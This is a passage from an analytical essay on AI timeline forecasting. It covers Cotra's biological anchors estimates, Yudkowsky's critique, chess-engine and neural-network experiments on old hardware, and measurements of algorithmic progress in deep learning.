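Cotra put most weight on estimates that use the brain only to set the size of the model. Her figure for running a human-level program was 10^16 FLOP/s. She assumed the model would use about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, within the range she thought plausible for networks like those of the time. This gave it about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

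A larger model needs more training examples. In the experiments that Cotra relied on, the number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. A commenter on the two-year update gives Cotra's median as 22 trillion examples.

The cost also depends on what she called the horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that learns to predict the next word finds out at once, but one that learns to run a company may have to wait years. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the calculation is:

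10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds per example × 2.2 × 10^13 examples ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

Cotra's median was about 10^31 for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for horizons of around nine hours, and 10^38 for horizons of around a year. She argued that long horizons might be necessary because people can spend months mastering a new skill, and evolution may have needed feedback from many whole lifetimes to produce that ability.

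Horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training goes to tasks lasting a second, the same share of the remainder goes to somewhat longer tasks, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about 150,000. Nobody had measured this share for anything like a human-level mind.

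In all these cases, the finished model needs only 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed. A project that trained the nine-hour version in a year would have enough hardware to run about 95 billion copies of it at once.

### Evolution as a search

Cotra's highest estimate assumes that developers have to do as much computation as evolution did. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the typical animal was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might do 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at once. Together they would have done 10^25 FLOP every second, for a total of about 10^41 FLOP.

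Cotra thought that developers could probably do better than evolution. Animal populations grew as large as their surroundings could feed, which was larger than an efficient search would need, and an animal's survival depended on luck as well as ability. AI had also learned to recognize objects and control movement with very little computation compared with evolution, since AlphaStar's entire training used less than a second's worth of evolution's computation. But she suspected that the estimate left out some of evolution's computation, such as what went on inside cells before neurons existed. It also counts only the animals' brains, and a programmer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate their surroundings too. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviewed the criticisms of this estimate and proposed another based on thermodynamics.

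The table gives Cotra's medians and the probability she assigned to each approach. The last column shows how long Roadrunner, at 10^15 FLOP/s, would have taken to do the training.

| What the estimate is based on | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability | Years on the fastest supercomputer of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 320,000 |
| A brain-sized network, short horizons | 10^31 | 20% | 3 × 10^8 |
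| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10^11 |
| A brain-sized network, medium horizons | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 10^12 |
| A brain-sized network, long horizons | 10^38 | 15% | 3 × 10^15 |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 3 × 10^18 |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough with the methods of 2020.

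Cotra thought the most likely way for the adjusted lifetime figure to be right was for a model that ran on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s to be enough, and for it to learn from very short tasks. She considered this quite unlikely, because it would make human designs much more efficient than the brain. A 2008 desktop delivered about 10^11 FLOP/s, so her scenario is close to Yudkowsky's guess about that machine. But even if such a model were enough, training it with 10^28 FLOP would have taken the desktop three billion years.

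### How much a newborn's brain already contains

Whether evolution's 10^41 FLOP should count toward the compute needed to produce a mind depends on how much of the training happened before birth. One commenter on the two-year update compared a newborn's brain to an already trained network, with evolution as the training. The commenter who had used the lower lifetime figure replied that the genome is far too small to hold much of what an adult knows. That commenter estimated that a person takes in about 10^15 bits through the senses by age 30. The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, and much of that describes the workings of cells.

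A third commenter objected that by this count a child gets far more training data than any language model of the time, so people can't be such efficient learners. The reply was that most sensory data is of little use, and that people learn abstract subjects from perhaps 10^10 bits of carefully chosen language. The case of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and became an author, suggests that a mind can do without much of the other sensory data.

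I think the reply is right about where most of an adult's knowledge comes from. But the size of the genome limits only how much evolution put into the starting program, not how hard that program was to find, just as we can't tell from a password's length how many guesses it will take. Finding the program could also take far fewer than 10^41 operations, because most of the brains in Cotra's sum belonged to worms and much of the selection was for things like resistance to disease.

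The genome estimate in the table comes from this idea. A 750-megabyte program would barely fit on a CD, so perhaps developers could search among compact programs that grow into large minds. Cotra doubted that they could do this soon. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations per second, compared with at most a few hundred in the networks of the time. She argued that if such designs were easy to find, researchers would already have been using them to save money. It was also unclear whether ordinary training methods would work on them.

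### How the forecast changed

Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to get a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In an update two years later, she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that AI that automated most AI research might be enough to bring about the wider transformation. Such an AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

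By early 2026 Cotra was working at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering abilities at the end of the year already felt "much too conservative". She kept her January estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, but thought this was much more likely within three to five years.

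In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's original date to algorithmic progress, which she had said was the part of her forecast she had studied least. She assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while later measurements suggested about 200%. Over six years, the first rate reduces a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 6 × 10^33, and the second to about 4 × 10^31. Cotra also capped the total reduction. Under the lifetime estimate, for example, she let the compute requirement fall at most a hundredfold by 2100.

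### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attacked the whole approach. He argued that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had good graphs of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. The computing power needed to make a mind was therefore not a fixed number that they could derive from biology.

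Yudkowsky recalled that in about 2006 somebody calculated that evolution took around 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. He dismissed the figure as ridiculously high because people would repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, so almost anything they learned would reduce the computation needed. Knowledge, he wrote, "is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". He says he did not foresee that developers would train large networks by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter a little in whatever direction reduces the error. Gradient descent on a brain-sized network was the method known in 2020 that needed the least computation, and he expected an estimate based on it to be too high for the same reason.

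The logic of this argument is hard to fault. The compute that one method needs is an upper limit on what the best method needs, but not a lower limit. Cotra's estimate of 10^34 FLOP therefore doesn't rule out finding a human-level program with 10^20.

Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently. The argument works well against the lifetime and evolution estimates. It is less convincing against the estimates for brain-sized networks, because Cotra took the number of training examples these networks need from experiments on real AI systems and used the brain only to choose their size.

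He also tested Cotra's assumption about progress against the past. If better methods merely halve the computing power needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first reached that level. He thought this plainly false. Cotra had allowed separately for breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, which answers part of the objection, but his point was that she couldn't say when one would come.

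Yudkowsky reluctantly offered something like an estimate of his own. According to Alexander's account, excerpted in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky thought Moravec was wrong to ignore training, and that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. On Cotra's unadjusted figures, that range runs from 10^24 FLOP for a childhood to 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

### Whether Yudkowsky misread Moravec

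Several people who commented on the essay thought it unfair to Moravec. Cannell called it "straw-manning", and gwern said that Moravec had treated cheap computing power as a prerequisite for research to begin in earnest. Yudkowsky suggested that by 1998 Moravec might have been updating the same wrong argument because ten more years had made his earlier prediction look less likely. Christiano called this uncharitable. He traced the essay's date of 2010 to Moravec's forecast for supercomputers, and took Moravec to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, the date for personal computers. Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed the 1988 book, where the most precise date he found for AI itself was a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

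The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still describes Moravec as predicting human-level AI for 2010 and later revising the date to 2040. It was also unfair to accuse Moravec of ignoring the work of finding the program, since his example of ten researchers with enormous computers was about that work.

### How much knowledge depends on computing power

Carl Shulman gave a more fundamental response to Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. Faster computers also helped people find better methods, by allowing more experiments and making it worthwhile to develop methods that need a lot of compute. He concluded that hardware was the largest source of change and deserved the most attention in a forecast. If he is right,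 knowledge depends partly on hardware, and someone with only a 1996 desktop would have little chance of acquiring the knowledge that would make it sufficient.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether anyone could match GPT-3 by scaling up a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered people by rearranging their own words. Mark Xu suggested that adding compute helps each method only within a certain range, and that newer methods are better mainly because their range extends further. If so, a new method may be little better than an old one on a small computer.

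Shulman's history is a good reason to expect that finding powerful AI will take a lot of compute, but it doesn't show how much compute the resulting AI must use. Charlie Steiner pointed out that everything Shulman said about the past could be true even if better software can change the hardware AI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cannell took a position between theirs. He agreed with Shulman about hardware, but thought Cotra had spread her probability over many poorly grounded estimates. He also thought that the important advances change how performance grows with compute, rather than saving a fixed percentage of compute each year.

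Karnofsky defended Cotra's approach on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, since an upper limit on cost can show that AI should be affordable by a certain date, but not whether a much smaller computer would be enough.

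In 2026, Alexander saw no sign yet of the kind of new paradigm he had understood Yudkowsky to predict, and he thought progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. But he thought Yudkowsky had been basically right to argue that AI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because people would find better ones in the meantime. In Alexander's view, existing methods had succeeded.

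### Whether anyone could check the claim

If the compute a mind needs always depends on what people know, the claim about old computers may seem impossible to refute, because a believer can blame any program's failure on a small machine on its designers' lack of knowledge. A working program would prove the claim, but disproving it would require showing that every possible program needs more speed or memory than the machine has. Mathematicians have found such proofs very difficult even for simple, exactly defined tasks, and nobody has an exact definition of a human-level mind.

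Failed searches are some evidence that programs able to run a human-level mind on a 1996 desktop are rare, very hard to find or nonexistent, though they don't show which. If there were many such programs, people would probably have found one by now, or at least some that came close. Measurements of how much computation it takes to develop AI are more informative. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the rate Alexander reports, it would take nearly forty years to reach what a 1996 desktop could do in one year. If the improvement stops long before then, it will be reasonable to doubt that anyone could develop a mind on such a machine, although a finished one might still run on it.

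Yudkowsky's argument also counts against his own most specific guess, that a 1996 desktop would be enough. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum thread from December 2025, he summed up his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know". He can still be confident that a mind could use less computation than the brain without knowing how much less. But the desktop guess is a claim about how far the requirement can fall, and by his own account nobody knows that.

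## What modern programs can do on old computers

Chess is the easiest place to test whether poor programs held old computers back, because playing strength is measured numerically and a modern program can play at the speed of a decades-old machine. McCarthy had already predicted the result of such a test. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ while examining about 200 million positions a second. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, took this as proof that "brute calculating ability" could match human mental faculties.

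McCarthy took the amount of computation used by champion-level chess programs as a sign of how little anyone understood about thinking. In *AI as Sport*, a 1997 book review in *Science*, he wrote that "champion-level play is possible with enormously less computation". Ten years later he still expected programs of human strength to need far less, once people knew how human players play.

McCarthy had three human methods in mind. People look only at promising moves, while most programs since about 1969 had looked at all of them. People also remember that a move has just failed in a similar position, while programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into regions, think about each separately, and then consider how they interact. He thought a person would play almost as well on a board of 8 squares by 32, where a program of the time could not search deeply.

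He proposed encouraging better methods through tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on a standard personal computer. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) and Google launched a similar contest in 2024, with a memory limit of 5 megabytes. A forum member noted in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2024) that many early chess computers had only one kilobyte.

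### New chess programs on old machines

*Measuring hardware overhang* came close to directly testing McCarthy's prediction. In 2019 a forum member named Hippke had Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, play about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which computers would have been that slow.

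Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. For example, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850, and Stockfish 8 reached that level at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100-megahertz 486, a home computer processor from 1994, delivers about 70 MIPS. So a home computer with the right program could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

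By Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to about 3 million MIPS, so Stockfish needed about 45,000 times less computation. This strongly supports McCarthy's prediction, but Deep Blue was easy to improve on because IBM's engineers relied on hundreds of special chips and had little need to limit computation. Hippke estimated that Stockfish needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the ordinary programs of Deep Blue's day.

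Christiano then offered up to $10,000 for a more careful version of the experiment, and in July 2021 Hippke published revised measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. They start from Stockfish 8's rating of 3,302 on a public list when it examines 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke halved the number of positions twelve times and had each version play the one before. The table shows some of the results. I have added the time two old computers would need for each move at the speeds Hippke collected, which were 6,200 positions a second for a 75-megahertz Pentium and 1,000 for a 33-megahertz 386.

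| Positions per move | Rating | Time per move, Pentium (1995) | Time per move, 386 (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 47 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 2.9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 22 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 11 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 3 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 0.7 seconds | 4 seconds |

Hippke concluded from the new figures that a home computer running a modern program could have matched Kasparov in 1997, and that the programs of the day first did so on home computers in about 2006. The 1997 date looks too late to me. Tournament games that allow two hours for forty moves give a player three minutes per move, and at that pace even the 386 would reach a rating of nearly 3,000. The 1997 date fits the table only if the program gets about one second per move, the limit McCarthy proposed.

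An earlier date would also be uncertain. The public list ranks programs against each other, so a rating of 2,850 there may not equal Kasparov's 2,850. Hippke's first experiment converted speeds differently and implies that a 386 would have been too slow. The experiment also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, though extra memory for storing positions adds only a few rating points. The true date could be several years before 1997, but none of these figures implies a date after 1997.

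The machines McCarthy had in mind are a harder test of the claim. On speed alone, the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level. The fastest computers of 1970 were about half as fast as necessary, and the PDP-10 in McCarthy's laboratory would have needed nearly seven hours per move.

Stockfish is efficient largely because it uses the first method on McCarthy's list, searching unpromising moves only briefly or not at all. But it doesn't divide the board into regions, and it still examines tens of thousands of positions to match a person who considers very few. The methods that nobody has managed to program may save more computation. Hippke was doubtful, and guessed that the total saving over programs of the period would be less than a thousandfold, because "there is only so much you can do" on a very slow machine.

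### Old chess programs on new machines

The reverse experiment runs an old program on a modern computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke did this with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, and played it against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that Stockfish is far better, but we can't measure by how much because Rebel never scored.

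Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, but good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those years. Giving the old version eight times as much compute gained it 189 rating points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a public list, or 631 when versions of Stockfish played only each other. Hardware therefore accounts for between 30% and 50% of the improvement, and better software for the rest. Hippke tested only very fast games, so the shares might differ at tournament speed.

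Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he reported that modern software could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same compute by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software looks much more important for matching the programs of 2015, because no affordable amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to that level.

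So the answer depends on the level of play. Much of the progress in chess software was scale-dependent, meaning that a better method's advantage grows with the compute used. Shulman similarly said in the same thread that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware and that much software work consists of adapting to bigger machines. Charlie Steiner replied that modern Stockfish still beat the old programs on equal hardware, unless the hardware was so old that Stockfish wouldn't fit in memory. Hippke's first experiment supports both of them. Stockfish was ahead at every speed tested, but its lead shrank on computers as slow as a 386.

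In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a member of a computer chess forum proposed a stricter test. He argued that if programmers had really improved their algorithms, the improvements should fit into 64 kilobytes of program and 8 kilobytes of working memory, on the kind of chip that chess computers used around 1990. Any that didn't fit might be progress in hardware. This is too strict as a definition of progress, but it is a fair test of the claim that old computers lacked only the right program, because that program would have to fit on them.

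Chess may not be typical. People have worked on chess programs since the 1950s, and most of the gains came from many small tricks. In other fields, a single idea might reduce the computation needed by far more. Christiano knew of very few cases where this had happened with a problem people already cared about, since researchers usually find the big savings early. Computer scientists ran a similar test on programs that look for ways to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and found that twenty years of better software had helped at least as much as twenty years of better hardware.

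### What it took to develop these programs

Stockfish 8 would have run on a 486, but nobody could have developed it on one in the same way. Its developers test a change by having the new version play thousands of quick games against the old one. A quick game takes about a minute, so 5,000 games take one core of a modern processor three and a half days. By Hippke's figures, such a core is about 700 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, which would have needed almost seven years to test that one change. Developers in 1995 could have played shorter games, but those would have measured how well the program plays with hardly any time to search.

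Programs that learn chess for themselves need even more. According to Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, DeepMind trained AlphaZero with 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips. AlphaZero's training for chess took nine hours. If every chip ran at its full speed of 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second, the total was:

5,000 chips × 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second × 32,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 operations

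The 1996 desktop, at 4 × 10^8 operations per second, would have needed over a million years to find the chess program by the methods used. Chess is therefore a clear case of a program that takes little computation to run but a lot to find, although a cleverer programmer might have found one with much less computation.

### Neural networks on old machines

Programs like AlphaZero perform worse on old computers than Stockfish does. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, a free program of the same type, and estimated that it would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but that Stockfish 8 would reach the same rating with about half the compute. A large enough network might not fit in an old computer's memory. A commenter on *Measuring hardware overhang* replied that these networks process a position one layer at a time, so an old computer could still run the program, though more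 slowly, by holding only one layer in memory at a time.

Neural networks already ran on 1980s computers, so one can also ask how much better those networks could have been. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had only 9,760 parameters and trained on 7,291 small images for three days on a workstation. It misread 5% of the digits in a test. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images were lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.1%.

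Karpathy then improved the copy with methods researchers had learned since 1989. He changed how the training procedure measures errors and adjusts the parameters, shifted the images slightly to create more variety, and switched off random parts of the network during training so that it wouldn't rely too heavily on any of them. The network now misread 32 digits, or 1.6%. Once trained, it would have run as fast as the original on the 1989 workstation, but training it there would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three. When he also used seven times as many training images, it misread 24.

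This is good evidence that the computers of 1989 could have done better with modern knowledge. But thirty-three years of research cut the errors by only about 60% in a network of the same size, and Karpathy was running out of ideas. He tried a miniature version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it did worse than the old design. He concluded that if he had traveled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. Many of the inventions since then help only in much larger networks.

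Hobbyists have also run language models on old home computers. Yeo (2025) adapted a short program by Karpathy to run under DOS, the operating system of most early PCs. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a similar project on a Pentium II that cost about £119 second-hand. A third project, *vellm*, stores each parameter in one byte instead of four, so a larger model fits in the same memory. The table gives their speeds in word-pieces per second.

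| Processor | Memory | 260,000 parameters | 15 million parameters | 42 million parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 32 MB | 2.1 | not run | not run | Yeo |
| Pentium OverDrive, 83 MHz | 48 MB | not run | 0.27 | 0.11 | vellm |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996 laptop) | 96 MB | 15.3 | 0.43 | not run | Yeo |
| Pentium II | 128 MB | 39.3 | 1.03 | not run | EXO Labs |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz (2001) | 512 MB | 80 | 2.35 | 0.89 | Yeo |

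These models are very weak. Karpathy trained them only on simple stories for small children, and they can't write anything else. The 15-million-parameter model can produce a passable story about a little girl named Lily, but it takes about twelve minutes to write 200 word-pieces on the Pentium OverDrive. It can't hold a conversation or answer questions about the world.

EXO Labs also estimated the speed of a more useful model, the billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It doesn't fit in the Pentium II's memory, so the computer would have to keep reading it from the disk. It would produce one word-piece every 108 seconds, and an answer of a hundred words would take about four hours. Much newer but still outdated hardware does far better. *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running a 26-billion-parameter model on an old server processor.

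The hobbyists' speeds also show how far real programs fall short of a processor's theoretical speed. With 15 million parameters, each word-piece takes about 30 million FLOP, so the 1996 laptop was doing only about 13 million FLOP per second, or about 3% of the peak I used earlier for a 1996 desktop with a similar processor. This is partly because the computer has to fetch 60 megabytes of parameters from memory for every word-piece. More careful programming might make the model several times faster, but it would still only be able to write children's stories.

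These people wanted to see whether a familiar kind of program would run at all on an old computer, not to find the most capable program it could run, so their results give only a minimum for what such machines can do. The results do make it hard to believe that scaled-down versions of today's methods would produce a human-level mind on a 1996 desktop. Anyone who still thinks such a mind is possible has to expect it from a very different program.

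### Whether a 286 could catch a ball

Some people have tried to work out what an old computer could not do, however good its program. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence needs little computing power, one commenter asked whether an Intel 286, a home computer processor from the early 1980s, could catch a ball thrown from ten or fifteen feet away.

The commenter assumed that the computer would need three pictures of the ball to predict its path, each a gray image of 320 by 240 pixels. To find the ball, it would apply a simple filter, which multiplies each pixel and its eight neighbors by fixed numbers and adds up the results. That takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. On a 286, a multiplication takes 13 ticks of the processor's clock and an addition takes 7, and at 12.5 megahertz each tick lasts 80 billionths of a second. So the time for one image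 is:

76,800 pixels × 9 × (13 + 7) ticks × 80 nanoseconds ≈ 1.1 seconds

Processing three images would take 3.3 seconds, and by then the ball would be on the floor. The commenter thought this estimate was generous, because real image processing takes more work than one filter and the computer would also lose time moving numbers around. The other person in the argument conceded.

An engineer who had written vision programs by hand replied that nobody with so slow a computer would do it that way. The engineer cited a 1985 paper about sorting tomatoes as an example of image processing from before computers were fast, and suggested looking at only one pixel in sixteen at first, which leaves an image of 80 by 60. Once the program has found something interesting, it can examine that area closely and ignore the rest in later pictures. The engineer had once used this approach to make a program run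 almost four times as fast while using a twentieth of the processor's time instead of all of it. People see in much the same way, because human vision is sharp only in a spot about one degree wide.

Even with the original filter, looking at one pixel in sixteen cuts the time for the first image to about 0.07 seconds. If the program then needs only a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each of the other two images, they take about 0.015 seconds each. The total is about a tenth of a second, which leaves time to move a hand. The original calculation therefore no longer rules out a 286 catching a ball, though it's still unproven that one could do so in an ordinary room, where the background might confuse such a simple program.

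The commenter had calculated how much computation one method needs and assumed that the task itself requires that much. To prove that a computer is too slow for a task, one has to find work that no program could avoid. Surprisingly little work is unavoidable, and a program doesn't even have to look at every pixel.

Limits on memory are firmer. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and at the speed in the commenter's example it can read about 6 megabytes a second. It therefore can't run any program that must read more than that for each second of thought, however good its algorithm. By Landauer's measurements, a person learns a few hundred megabytes in a lifetime, far more than a 286's memory or a typical 1980s hard disk could hold. This is an obstacle to putting an educated adult's knowledge on a 286. It is much less of an obstacle to running a mind that knows little but reasons well, or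 one that can look things up elsewhere.

### Whether programmers soon exhaust a machine

Cannell argued more broadly from the history of video games that if programmers reach the limits of each new machine within a few years, there is little reason to think that old computers still have room for a far better program. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he wrote that programmers had long ago got everything they could from the old Atari consoles. He added that no engineer, however clever, was likely to get Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for producing realistic graphics, to run on a graphics card from 2000, let alone on an Atari 2600 from the 1970s.

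The argument has some force, because game companies had strong reasons to get the most out of each machine and employed very good programmers to do it. But games differ from thinking in how much output they require. To show a realistic moving picture, a computer has to produce millions of pixels many times a second. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, so it can't do this however good the algorithm is. A chess move or a sentence is a tiny output by comparison, and nobody knows how much computation is needed to produce it.

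Chess also shows that the delay between fast enough hardware and the software to use it can be long. By Hippke's revised figures, home computers were fast enough to match Kasparov about nine years before the programs of the day could, and the first experiment implied a larger gap. The gap lasted despite plenty of competition among chess programmers. No one later went back to find out how well a 486 could play at its best. Hippke said that developers tune their programs for the speeds used in current competitions and tests, not for much slower machines.

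## What deep learning shows about algorithms and computing power

Chess programmers had faster computers to write for, so they never went back to find the best program for a 486. Deep learning developers have had even less reason to work on algorithms for older computers, because the compute they use for their largest training runs has grown about a billionfold since 2012.

### From AlexNet to the largest models

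The growth began with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It sorted images into a thousand categories, and the right category was among its first five guesses about 85% of the time. Its developers trained it on two graphics cards in less than a week, using about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The table shows how long old desktops, running at full speed, would have taken to do as much calculation as that training run.

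| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on a 2008 desktop | Time on a 1996 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 2 months | 40 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 95,000 years | 24 million years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 6 million years | 1.6 billion years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 160 million years | 40 billion years |

A 2008 desktop running for a year could do about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, so training Grok 4 took 160 million times as much computation. The largest training runs of 2026 may be bigger still, but companies rarely publish these figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. If that rate continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

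The table counts only the final training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on final runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. The title of Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, refers to runs per month, which gives an idea of how much room the leading companies now have for experiments.

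These models can do far more than AlexNet could. The best AI systems of late 2026 can finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. In 2021, Yudkowsky could still tell the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a conversation they later published, that "Go has fallen and Math has not".

AlexNet is good evidence that computers can be powerful enough for an advance before the software for it exists. A 2008 desktop with one of the best graphics cards could in theory have trained AlexNet in about a week. But nobody had shown that such a network would work so well, and the collection of photographs it learned from did not appear until 2009. By contrast, the fastest supercomputer of 2008 would have needed about 16,000 years to train Grok 4 with the methods its developers used. Whether better methods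 could have made that training feasible depends on how much computation they can save.

### How much better methods have saved

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from two earlier measurements of algorithmic efficiency. In one of them, published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared how much compute it took to train different networks to recognize photographs as well as AlexNet. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, to about 10^16 FLOP. At full speed, a 2008 desktop could do that much computation in thirty hours, and a 1996 desktop in about ten months.

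In practice, hobbyists who ran a language model on a processor similar to the 1996 desktop's got about 3% of its full speed. At that rate, the training would take nearly thirty years. The 1.2 million training photographs would not have fitted on the desktop's disk either. Even so, better methods alone brought the calculation within reach of much older hardware.

One forum commenter objected that the 44-fold saving applies to a single task and shouldn't count as a general improvement in software. The commenter compared it to compressing the same picture with a better program every year and treating the shrinking file as a measure of progress in all software. Another commenter said the saving was probably larger than the fall in the price of computing between 2012 and 2020, but that higher spending contributed more than either, helping the compute in the largest training runs grow more than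 10,000-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to records of hundreds of systems. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But the statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which Parker Whitfill, another researcher, pointed out is false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the model may attribute the effects of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues say that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

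In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led that work, later reviewed all the estimates. Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The review also includes a direct comparison that doesn't rely on a statistical model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute needed falls between twofold and fivefold a year.

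Ho also found the high estimates suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are not very different. Either most of the gain came from something other than the design, or a few design changes had effects that grew with model size.

### Improvements that need a large computer

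Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the modern improvements made their model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network many language models used before the transformer replaced it in the years after 2017. If the separate gains had multiplied, the model would have been 21.7 times as efficient.

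That is a tiny fraction of 22,000, so they repeated the comparison at several model sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so it was a scale-dependent improvement, like many in chess programs.

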